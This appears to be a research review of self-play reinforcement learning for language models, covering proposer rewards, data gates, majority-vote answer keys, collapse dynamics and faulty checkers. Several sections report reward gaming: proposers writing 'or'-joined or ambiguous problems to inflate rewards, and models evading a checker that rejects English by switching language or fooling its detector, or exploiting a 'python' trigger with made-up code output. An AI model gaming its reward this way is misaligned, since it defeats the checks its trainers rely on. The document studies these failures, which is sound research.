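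Take a theorem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts, with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions. Its scores are 0.75 and 6, so the product is 4.5. A theorem with the same solve rate and relevance but a complexity of 3 earns nothing. The ratings are less strict about relevance. An unrelated theorem with a relevance of 1, the simplest kind of conclusion and no redundant assumptions still gets 4 out of 8 from the Guide. (The trainer rescales the products to lie between 0 and 1 within each batch.)

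Self-play passed the fitted ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own fitted ceiling was 7% higher. After 200 rounds, the model had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could prove with four attempts each. But by then the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target, and a target counted as solved if any attempt had succeeded, so its higher total partly reflects the extra attempts. The solver was also learning, because its success rate with eight fresh attempts rose steadily.

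The method also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This comparison favours self-play because it includes only targets the baseline failed to solve, and because self-play had 8 million generations to solve them, compared with the baseline's 4 million.

### What happened without the judge

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score, the proposer began to write long theorems with conclusions of the form "A or B or C". The share of conclusions with this form rose to over 80%, compared with under 10% in the target set, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those of the targets.

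One likely reason is that joining statements with "or" can make an easy theorem hard to prove without making it false. A proof needs to establish only one of the statements. Suppose a theorem joins five statements, one easy and four hopeless, and the solver picks one at random. It succeeds in 20% of its attempts, so the theorem earns 0.8 from the solve-rate formula. The easy statement alone would earn nothing, because the solver would prove it every time. The longer theorem contains no more useful mathematics, but its solve rate makes it look like a good training problem.

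Without the Guide, the proposer supplied far more solvable theorems for training, but the solver proved fewer targets. So the number of problems with a suitable solve rate can rise while the problems become less useful.

The effect on the targets was small. The fitted ceilings were 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a gap of 1.6 points. Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve 100 times, using a random half of its data points each time, and its ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. They advise caution about gaps smaller than that. This gap is larger, but if each ceiling has an independent error of 1.1 points, their difference has an error of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. Leaving out the last 30% of the data also lowered the main run's ceiling by 1.6%.

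Refitting one curve doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ, and the study reports no repeat runs with other seeds. The run with the Guide was ahead throughout training, which is better evidence than the ceilings, but it is only one run. The Guide clearly changed what the proposer wrote, but it is much less certain whether it raised the number of targets the solver can eventually prove.

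The researchers also revised the rubric by hand during a long test run, reading the generated problems for flaws and rewriting the Guide's instructions to penalize them. The Guide is told to mark down conclusions with many alternatives, which is partly why such conclusions almost never appear. A longer run might produce another kind of useless problem that the rubric doesn't cover. Bailey and colleagues expect that the Guide itself would have to learn for the method to reach the hardest problems.

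### Targets, training and the solver's entropy

The other comparisons separate the effects of showing the proposer a target, training the proposer and choosing the solver's training method.

| Run | Proposer sees a target | Proposer learns | Guide | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | Most |
| No Guide | yes | yes | no | Somewhat fewer |
| Frozen proposer | yes | no | no | Fewer still, but more than ordinary reinforcement learning |
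| No target shown | no | yes | no | No more than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Solver trained with CISPO | yes | yes | yes | About as many as CISPO without self-play |

Showing the proposer the targets mattered more than the Guide. In the run without targets, the proposer received only a fixed prompt to write an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics. It wrote many theorems that were hard for the solver but solvable, yet the solver proved no more targets than it would have without self-play. This run also lacked the Guide, so the fair comparison is with the "No Guide" run, which used the same compiler and solve-rate reward but showed the proposer the targets. The "No Guide" run did much better.

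Freezing the proposer avoided the drift toward "or", but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer wrote. Fewer useful training problems remained, and the run became more and more like ordinary reinforcement learning. Although many of its theorems were convoluted, a proposer trained only on solve rates still did better than a frozen one.

CISPO, the objective that did well in the ScaleRL experiments, did worst of three methods on the Lean targets even before self-play. The solver's entropy collapsed, and its eight attempts at a problem nearly always all succeeded or all failed. This left the proposer with no reward to learn from, so it didn't improve, and adding the proposer made almost no difference to the fitted ceiling.

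The method that worked trains the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solves in at most half its attempts. Training on successes alone usually reduces entropy quickly, as Jin, Gao and colleagues found in mathematics. Leaving out the easier problems probably helps, because rewarding a solver for what it already does reliably reduces the variety of its proofs most. Self-play seems to help as well, since with this method entropy fell slowly in ordinary reinforcement learning but stayed stable when the proposer kept supplying new theorems. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could also work with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

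Another result suggests that the theorems helped the solver prove the particular targets they were related to. Among the last 300 targets that the solver proved, the proposer's related theorems became usable for training more often as the solver got closer to proving the target. We would expect this if the theorems were stepping stones, but also if the solver were improving for any other reason, because it would prove simpler relatives of a target before the target itself. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that the related theorems caused the success.

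### Rewarding measured progress

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measure usefulness instead of asking a model to judge it. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a proposer and a solver. It also needs hard problems with known answers. To find them, the researchers sampled 128 attempts at each problem in three collections of competition mathematics and kept only those on which every attempt failed. They used half for training and half for testing.

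SOAR has two training loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, the proposer writes four sets of 64 problems, with answers. In the inner loop, a copy of the solver trains on one of the sets for ten steps and then attempts 64 of the hard problems. If X is the set, the proposer's reward is

$$R(X) = \text{accuracy after training on } X - \text{accuracy before}$$

Four solver copies train on each set, and SOAR averages their results. It then discards the copies and starts the next round from the original solver. If the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, SOAR instead keeps one of the solvers trained on the best set as the new starting point. SOAR gives the proposer only the measured gain, not the hard problems themselves.

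The question about π would earn nothing on average, because practising it doesn't help with competition mathematics. It could still survive for a while, because every problem in a set gets the same reward, so one useless question among 63 good ones earns as much as the others. The signal is also weak. One extra correct answer in 64 is a gain of 0.016, so the threshold of 0.01 is an average improvement of less than one extra correct answer.

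To test the results, Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh solvers on the hard problems together with problems from different sources. The table gives pass@32 on the hard test problems, with standard deviations across runs. HARP and OlympiadBench are collections of competition problems. The proposers in the OlympiadBench column trained on HARP, except the one rewarded for solve rates, which used no hard problems.

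| Extra training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% ± 2.6 | 8.2% ± 1.0 | 6.9% ± 2.7 |
| From a proposer rewarded for solve rates | 14.1% ± 7.5 | 9.6% ± 2.1 | 9.1% ± 5.2 |
| From SOAR's trained proposer | 19.1% ± 3.7 | 11.2% ± 1.7 | 11.1% ± 2.9 |
| Sets that led SOAR to keep a better solver | 18.9% ± 5.3 | 12.3% ± 2.0 | 12.0% ± 3.0 |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8% ± 0.9 | 11.9% ± 0.9 | 14.6% ± 1.4 |

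On MATH, SOAR's problems roughly doubled pass@32 compared with training on the hard problems alone. Pass@1 rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, so a single attempt still almost always failed.

These problems were very hard for the original model, but without any training it solved 7.5% of the MATH test problems when given 32 new attempts at each. A problem that the model solves 0.5% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, and then a 15% chance of being solved at least once in the next 32. SOAR may therefore have made rare successes more common, rather than giving the model abilities it completely lacked.

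The comparison with solve-rate rewards favours SOAR, but the spreads of results overlap. Sundaram and colleagues trained three proposers with Absolute Zero's solve-rate reward. One produced problems that helped fresh solvers little or not at all on any of the collections, while the other two worked well. SOAR's proposers gave more consistent results, but those trained on MATH instead of HARP averaged 9.0% on OlympiadBench, about the same as the solve-rate proposers.

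The difference in variety is clearer. By the Vendi score, 128 problems from the untrained model contained about 35 distinct types. SOAR's proposers kept this number at 32 to 35, whereas it fell to 11 for the solve-rate proposers. SOAR has no diversity bonus, but a set of near-copies may help the solver less and therefore earn less reward.

The untrained proposer could already write useful problems, and some solvers trained on its problems did as well as those trained on SOAR's. Training the proposer mainly made good problem sets more frequent. The trained proposer was no better at solving the hard problems, so in this case writing useful problems and solving hard ones were largely separate skills.

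This takes a lot of computation. Each update of the proposer requires 16 short solver runs. A full SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model with only three billion parameters. The sets that led to a better solver contained 128 to 256 problems in total, so each problem took between 6 and 15 GPU-hours. Where suitable human-written problems exist, using them takes much less computation, and in these tests they worked about as well or better.

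To test whether extra computation alone would help, Sundaram and colleagues quadrupled the number of attempts per problem when training on the hard MATH problems. Pass@32 rose only to 12.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.4. This makes it less likely that computation explains all of SOAR's gain, but the two methods still didn't use equal amounts of it. Training a fresh solver normally takes about 96 GPU-hours, and even four times that is far less than SOAR uses.

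A method that uses less compute could combine the two approaches. Bailey and colleagues propose training the Guide on the solver's own history, for example by labelling a theorem as useful if it soon led to a solved target. Measured gains like SOAR's would be better labels than timing alone, and a project could collect them for a small sample of problems instead of for every update.

### Must a loop take in new information?

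In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain more generally why self-play stalls. In a closed loop, the same weights generate the problems, solutions and judgements, so the loop can produce more and more text with nothing new for the model to learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that lasting improvement requires the learnable information in the training data to increase from one round to the next.

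Their definition depends on the learner. For data X, consider every model P within a given limit on size and computation, and choose

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_P\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here |P| is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the model. For the best model P*, |P*| is the epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Dineen and colleagues tracked in R-Zero, and the second term measures what still looks random.

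A thousand copies of one easy problem contain little randomness and little structure. A thousand questions about distant digits of π contain about one bit of randomness each, but almost no structure for a model that can't compute the digits. Useful data lie between these extremes and contain patterns that the learner hasn't yet learned but can find.

A learner with limited computation can improve in a closed loop, even though processing information can't create more of it. For example, it's easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from the product. A proposer can therefore pick two primes, give the solver their product and ask for the factors, even though it couldn't solve that problem itself. The solver can then learn methods that were implicit in the rules but that it couldn't previously use. In Go, the rules are short, yet self-play has taken programs far beyond human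 skill.

Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that the proposer and the checker should improve along with the solver, and that the solver should get more parameters or more time to reason as the problems become richer. They also conclude that the system should look for outside information that suits its present ability, because a fixed collection of documents will eventually run out. But they note that a proposer can keep generating new and harder questions about the same document, which weakens this last point.

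Their experiments are small and don't test the proposed remedies. They used the three kinds of programming problem from Absolute Zero. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable information, and problems that ask for a whole program had more of it than those that ask only for an input or an output. As solvers got larger, measured learnable information first rose and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorizing the data. This makes the measure hard to use as a simple target for a growing model. Over several rounds of self-play, the measure fluctuated widely instead of rising. That fits their diagnosis, but they don't show that making it rise would have kept the solver improving.

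Learnable information also closes only part of the original gap. A proposer could invent a language with an elaborate grammar and write thousands of exercises in it. The exercises would be rich in structure, and a solver could make progress on them without getting better at mathematics. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that not everything learnable is useful for a given task, and that the measure is new and not widely validated.

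### What a checker, target problems and documents add

A proof checker's verdict on an attempt carries at most one bit of information, or about half a bit on average if one attempt in eight succeeds. This information adds up over millions of attempts, and the verdicts keep the solver from learning false proofs. But the verdicts concern only the theorems that the proposer chose. In the Lean run without targets, the checker was as reliable as in the other runs and the solver had plenty of solvable theorems, yet self-play did not increase the number of targets solved.

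Target problems give the proposer the direction it otherwise lacks. Of the parts Bailey and colleagues tested in Lean, letting the proposer read the target problems made the largest difference. In SOAR, the proposer receives only one number per set of problems, but that was enough to preserve variety and make the results more reliable. People wrote the original problems in both cases, so a loop that uses them is no longer closed, even if no one writes new problems during training.

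Documents can add facts and subjects that the model doesn't know well. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained one model as both proposer and solver, using 20,000 web documents. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. Later, it described a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asked for the distance to the star, which the solver had to work out from proportions.

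Qwen3-4B-Base's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 35.8% to 44.9% with SPICE, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero and 40.7% for Absolute Zero. In a separate comparison of SPICE with and without documents, the averages were 43.9% and 40.7%. The choice of documents also affected what the solver learned:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
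| General only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

This is good evidence that the documents contribute something specific, since a generic benefit from extra variety wouldn't follow the subject so closely.

Access to documents wasn't enough by itself, however. When Liu, Jin and colleagues kept the documents but used Absolute Zero's reward, the average was 40.7%, the same as without documents. R-Zero's reward gave 43.6%, and their own gave 44.9%. They criticize Absolute Zero's formula because it "conflates difficulty with learning value". Their own reward also depends only on difficulty:

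$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(V - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

V is the variance of the solver's scores, which equals s(1 − s) for a solve rate of s, so the reward peaks at a solve rate of one half. The better results therefore show only that one difficulty target worked better than another in this system, not that the reward can identify useful problems. Chae and colleagues found no such benefit when they moved Absolute Zero's target to one half, so the best target may also depend on where the problems come from.

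A multiple-choice question about an obscure detail in a document could still earn a high reward. If the solver doesn't know the detail and guesses among four options, it will typically get about two of eight attempts right. The variance is then 0.1875 and the reward is 0.82 out of 1. The proposer's instructions ask for questions that can be solved without the document, but the reward doesn't measure whether they can. The solver might learn a new fact from such a question, which would usually be more useful than a distant digit of π, but it wouldn't necessarily learn to reason better.

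## Ambiguous problems and wrong answer keys in self-play

Suppose a Python program puts the words "red", "green" and "blue" into a set and prints them one after another. The order can change each time the program starts, so if a proposer asks what the program prints, there are six equally good answers. A checker that runs the program once and compares every answer with that output does the comparison correctly, but it rejects the other five good answers.

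If a program's output can appear in six equally likely orders, a solver that analyses the program perfectly still matches the recorded output only one time in six. When the proposer's reward is one minus the solve rate, it averages about 0.83 for this problem, compared with 0.5 for a clear problem that the solver gets right half the time. Ambiguity raises the reward just as difficulty does, so training can favour ambiguous problems.

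Ambiguous problems have no single correct answer for a reward to match. Rewards can also be wrong in systems without a checker, which use the solver's own majority vote as the answer key.

### Seven runs with and without a data gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether filtering the problems prevents collapse. Their filter, called a data gate, decides which of the proposer's problems enter the training pool. The strict version runs each program twice and admits the problem only if the program finishes and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, every response that the software can parse goes in. (The Guide in Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiments instead changed the proposer's reward.)

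Even the strict gate lets some nondeterministic programs through. If the two runs order the words independently, the three-word program still passes one time in six. A program that gives the same output 90% of the time passes 82% of the time.

All the runs used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver, and trained it with GRPO for up to 700 steps. A grounded solver was rewarded for matching the program's real output. An intrinsic solver's reward for an answer was the share of its 16 attempts that gave that answer, so an answer given by 12 attempts earned 0.75 whether or not it was right. The proposer's reward was always one minus the solve rate. A grounded proposer's solve rate was measured against the program's real output, and an intrinsic proposer's against the output it had claimed.

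The first task was to predict what a Python program prints. The second used a small language built for the study, with 15 operators and two integer variables. Each valid expression has exactly one integer value for a given input, so outputs cannot be ambiguous. The table gives final accuracy on separate test problems.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
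| On | grounded | grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | grounded | intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | intrinsic | intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | grounded | grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | intrinsic | grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | grounded | intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | intrinsic | intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

When both roles had grounded rewards on Python, accuracy reached 0.71 with the gate and 0.002 without it. The models trained without the gate also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code.

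According to Pu and colleagues, the ungated Python runs failed in two ways. With grounded solvers, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects, and the reward stopped being informative. With intrinsic solvers, after about 200 steps the attempts agreed almost perfectly but almost none were right.

### Does every reward fail without a gate?

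According to the paper's abstract, no reward is sufficient without the gate. The results on the small language contradict this as a general rule, because the two ungated runs with grounded solvers ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting accuracy of 0.53. The test had 150 expressions, so each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, and neither final accuracy clearly differs from the starting one.

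Pu and colleagues acknowledge the exception and explain that the language itself acts as an "implicit gate" because it can't produce ambiguous outputs. This supports the narrower claim that a grounded solver needs problems with a single answer, which either a filter or the language can guarantee. It's less clear whether the gate helps a grounded solver learn on the small language, because the best ungated run solved only three fewer of the 150 problems than the weakest gated run.

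The intrinsic solvers collapsed on the small language too, so ambiguous outputs can't be the only cause. The gate for this language rejects expressions that fail on any of 25 test inputs, for example by dividing by zero. A failing expression has no correct value, but the solver's attempts can still all give the same value and earn the full reward.

The study also reports a "Grounded Proposer Paradox", in which an intrinsic solver on Python without the gate collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer was grounded. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts agree sooner. However, the finding comes from one pair of runs, and on the small language the solver with the grounded proposer finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

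### How many bad problems a run can tolerate

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate has to be by letting each failing problem through with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. They tried seven leak rates on Python, with intrinsic rewards in both roles.

With no leak, test accuracy on the task was 0.674, and the solver's agreement reward exceeded its true accuracy on the training problems by 0.16. A leak rate of 0.05 widened that gap to 0.44 but left test accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20, but fell to 0.004 at a rate of 0.40. This collapse was not visible in a broader average that included other tasks, which was 0.329 at a leak rate of 0.40, slightly above its starting value.

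The share of bad problems in the pool depends on both the leak rate and what the proposer writes. If 30% of proposals fail the gate, a leak rate of 0.40 makes about 15% of the admitted problems bad. If 80% fail, the share rises to about 62%. A proposer that drifts toward failing programs can therefore make most of the admitted problems bad even at a moderate leak rate, which may explain the sudden drop between 0.20 and 0.40.

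Another experiment suggests that results vary a lot between runs. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then switched to a leak rate of 0.05. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that kept the strict gate. Yet the run that had the same leak rate from the beginning finished with almost the same accuracy as the strict one. It would be odd for a leak to do more harm because it started later. The study doesn't report the spread across seeds, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the difference between gated and ungated runs on Python is too large to be explained by ordinary variation.

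A strict gate didn't keep the solver improving either. In the gated run with grounded rewards, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, rose more slowly until step 440 while the solver reused old problems, and then stalled. Late in the strictly gated run of the leak experiment, only 0.7% of the 128 proposals per step entered the pool, or about one new problem per step.

Pu and colleagues attribute the limits to difficulty rather than to the gate. If the gate had been rejecting most of the proposals, leak rates of up to 0.20 should have raised the share admitted, but they didn't. If they're right, a looser gate would add bad problems without fixing the shortage of good ones. They recommend occasionally adding problems from outside.

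### When the majority supplies the answer key

R-Zero uses the solver's most common answer to a problem as the key. Huang and colleagues had the solver answer each new problem ten times and kept the problem only if three to seven of the answers matched the key.

Suppose the correct answer is 15, but four of the ten answers are 12, three are 15 and the other three are all different. The key will be 12, the most common answer. In a later group with the same mix of answers, GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of +1.22 and each 15 an advantage of −0.82. Training then makes the correct answer less likely, even though the software that compares answers works correctly.

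Huang and colleagues use the three-to-seven range partly to control quality, because very low agreement often indicates an unclear problem or an unreliable answer key. Removing this filter lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 31.2% to 26.7% on general reasoning and from 49.1% to 47.4% on mathematics. But the filter only measures agreement, so it still admits a wrong key whenever enough attempts make the same mistake.

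The share of correct answer keys fell over R-Zero's rounds. Performance eventually fell too, and sooner in smaller models. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in the first round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds. Wrong keys are a plausible cause, but the problems were also becoming more repetitive, and these results don't distinguish the effects of the two.

*AERO* (2026) reports the same trend in another self-play system. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, majority-vote keys were 35.06% correct by the fifth round. The paper attributes the decline to harder problems, so a solver can produce worse keys even while it improves. The paper's own correction method produced more accurate keys than voting in every round, but those keys also became less accurate over time.

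By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) found that self-made answer keys became more accurate over three rounds. That method worked through a given pool of unlabelled problems, so no proposer was making the problems harder as the solver improved. Self-made keys therefore don't have to get worse, but a proposer that always aims for the edge of the solver's ability picks the problems on which the majority answer is least reliable.

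### Why agreement can end in one answer

If a solver gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, two of its attempts agree 38% of the time. If it always gives the same answer, two attempts always agree. A reward for agreement is therefore highest when the solver stops varying its answer, even if that answer is wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the effect on one problem. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of a KL penalty toward the current policy. If training ran to its optimum after a vote, the new probability p′ would satisfy

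$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β set to 1 for illustration, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83%, and then 93% over three votes. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100%.

In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the reward for matching the majority kept rising while accuracy fell. He et al. tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five kinds of reward computed from the model's own outputs, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

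This casts doubt on whether a data gate makes agreement rewards safe. The problems had known answers, so a filter for ambiguity would have admitted nearly all of them, yet the model still collapsed. The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* lasted up to 700 steps with eight solver problems per step, or at most 5,600 problems. He and colleagues' longest-lasting run went through about twelve times as many problems before it collapsed. The model, the problems and the exact reward also differed, but a longer gated run might well fail too.

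The equation above doesn't explain why accuracy falls, however. If the model settled on its first majority answer to each problem, accuracy would level off at the share of problems where that answer was right. Instead, models can end up giving the same answer to every problem.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to the weights that problems share. In Ding's simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, plus and minus, and its logit is

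$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where u_i belongs to problem i alone, v is common to all the problems, and λ sets how strongly v affects each one. With three attempts per vote, the average push toward the preferred answer is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where p is that answer's probability.

Suppose half the problems lean toward plus and half toward minus, so their pushes on v cancel. If chance then moves v slightly toward plus, the model becomes more confident on the plus problems, which push harder, and less confident on the minus problems, which push less. The imbalance grows as long as the preferred answers have probabilities below about 79%. Above that, greater confidence weakens the push, and the imbalance shrinks.

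More problems make the collapse more likely because each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal. With a larger set, the problems take longer to become confident, while the shared bias keeps growing at the same rate. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems, roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F^{*}/F_0)}$$

Here F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096, F₀ is the push at the start, and 2.6 comes from fitting simulations. If λ is 0.1 and the preferred answers start at 62%, F₀ is 0.058 and the critical number is about 510. Simulations with these values gave 536. The initial majority was right on 80% of the simulated problems. In smaller sets accuracy stayed near 80%, and in larger ones it fell to 50% as the agreement reward approached 1.

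The theory fits a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable on up to 128 problems but failed on 512 or more. Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer that compares the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. A version designed to cancel any shift common to all inputs never collapsed, but adding a common shift back made it collapse.

Predicting which networks would collapse was harder. Measurements taken before training gave the right prediction in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test pretrained language models, so self-play researchers can't yet use the formula to work out how many problems are safe.

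R-Zero discards problems on which more than seven of ten answers agree, so it keeps the kind on which this shared bias could grow. But it sets each answer key before the solver trains on it, so a growing bias can't change the keys until the next round. R-Zero's decline may therefore come mainly from wrong keys rather than a drift toward one universal answer.

### What a bonus for rare answers can and can't fix

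One remedy is to reward unusual answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large this bonus must be. Each attempt gets an extra reward of −c log(n/G), where n of the G attempts gave that answer and c sets the size of the bonus.

When seven of eight attempts in a group agree, each of the seven gets a reward of 1 + 0.13c and the eighth gets 2.08c. The rare answer therefore gets the higher reward once c exceeds 1/log 7, or 0.514. If the trainer adds the bonus after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this threshold is about three times as high, because the division widens the gap between the majority and the rare answer from 1 to 3.02.

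The test used 128 problems from MATH500, chosen so that the most common initial answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps of majority-vote training without a bonus, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B settled on a single answer for 66–79% of the problems that were still open at the start. With c at 0.6 and the bonus added before the division, that share fell to 0–1.9% over six seeds. Adding the same bonus after the division left it at 62–77%.

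The bonus preserved more correct answers but made single attempts less accurate. Pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it, while pass@1 was 36.5% with it and 48.1% without. When a separate model chose the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus, 52.6% without it and 60.3% for the untrained model. On these problems, majority-vote training made the model a worse source of candidate solutions, and the bonus only partly offset the loss.

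A bonus that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single problem in isolation, such a bonus preserves the order of the answers' probabilities. If the answer 12 starts out more likely than 15, it stays more likely, and only outside evidence, such as a checker's result, can reverse the order.

### Wrong scores on a fixed set of problems

When people supply the problems, a faulty checker often does less damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers for up to 500 steps. Training with a perfect checker raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. They then added one kind of error at a time to the checker.

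| Error in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower progress |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse |

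A model can learn to avoid systematic rejections. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

Wrongly accepted answers are more dangerous because the model can learn to produce them. By about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses was rewarding almost every wrong answer, so rewards within each group hardly differed and the model had little left to learn from. The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. "Certainly" usually preceded ordinary, mostly correct working. With "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output, so the reward strengthened a habit that made their arithmetic worse.

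The checker's initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of how well training went. In one test, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed every estimate in the same direction.

In self-play, the proposer can also increase the number of errors by writing more problems that cause them. Pu and colleagues argue that this makes self-play less tolerant of noise than training on fixed problems. They cite a proof that random scoring errors don't prevent learning as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Their leak experiment doesn't test this directly, because the leak rate measures bad problems rather than wrong scores, and the solver's agreement reward never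 used a checker. A direct test would use the same faulty checker in two runs, one with fixed problems and one with a proposer.

In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker on one step in ten made most plateaus temporary. With "python", that only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, most of the models kept using the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.
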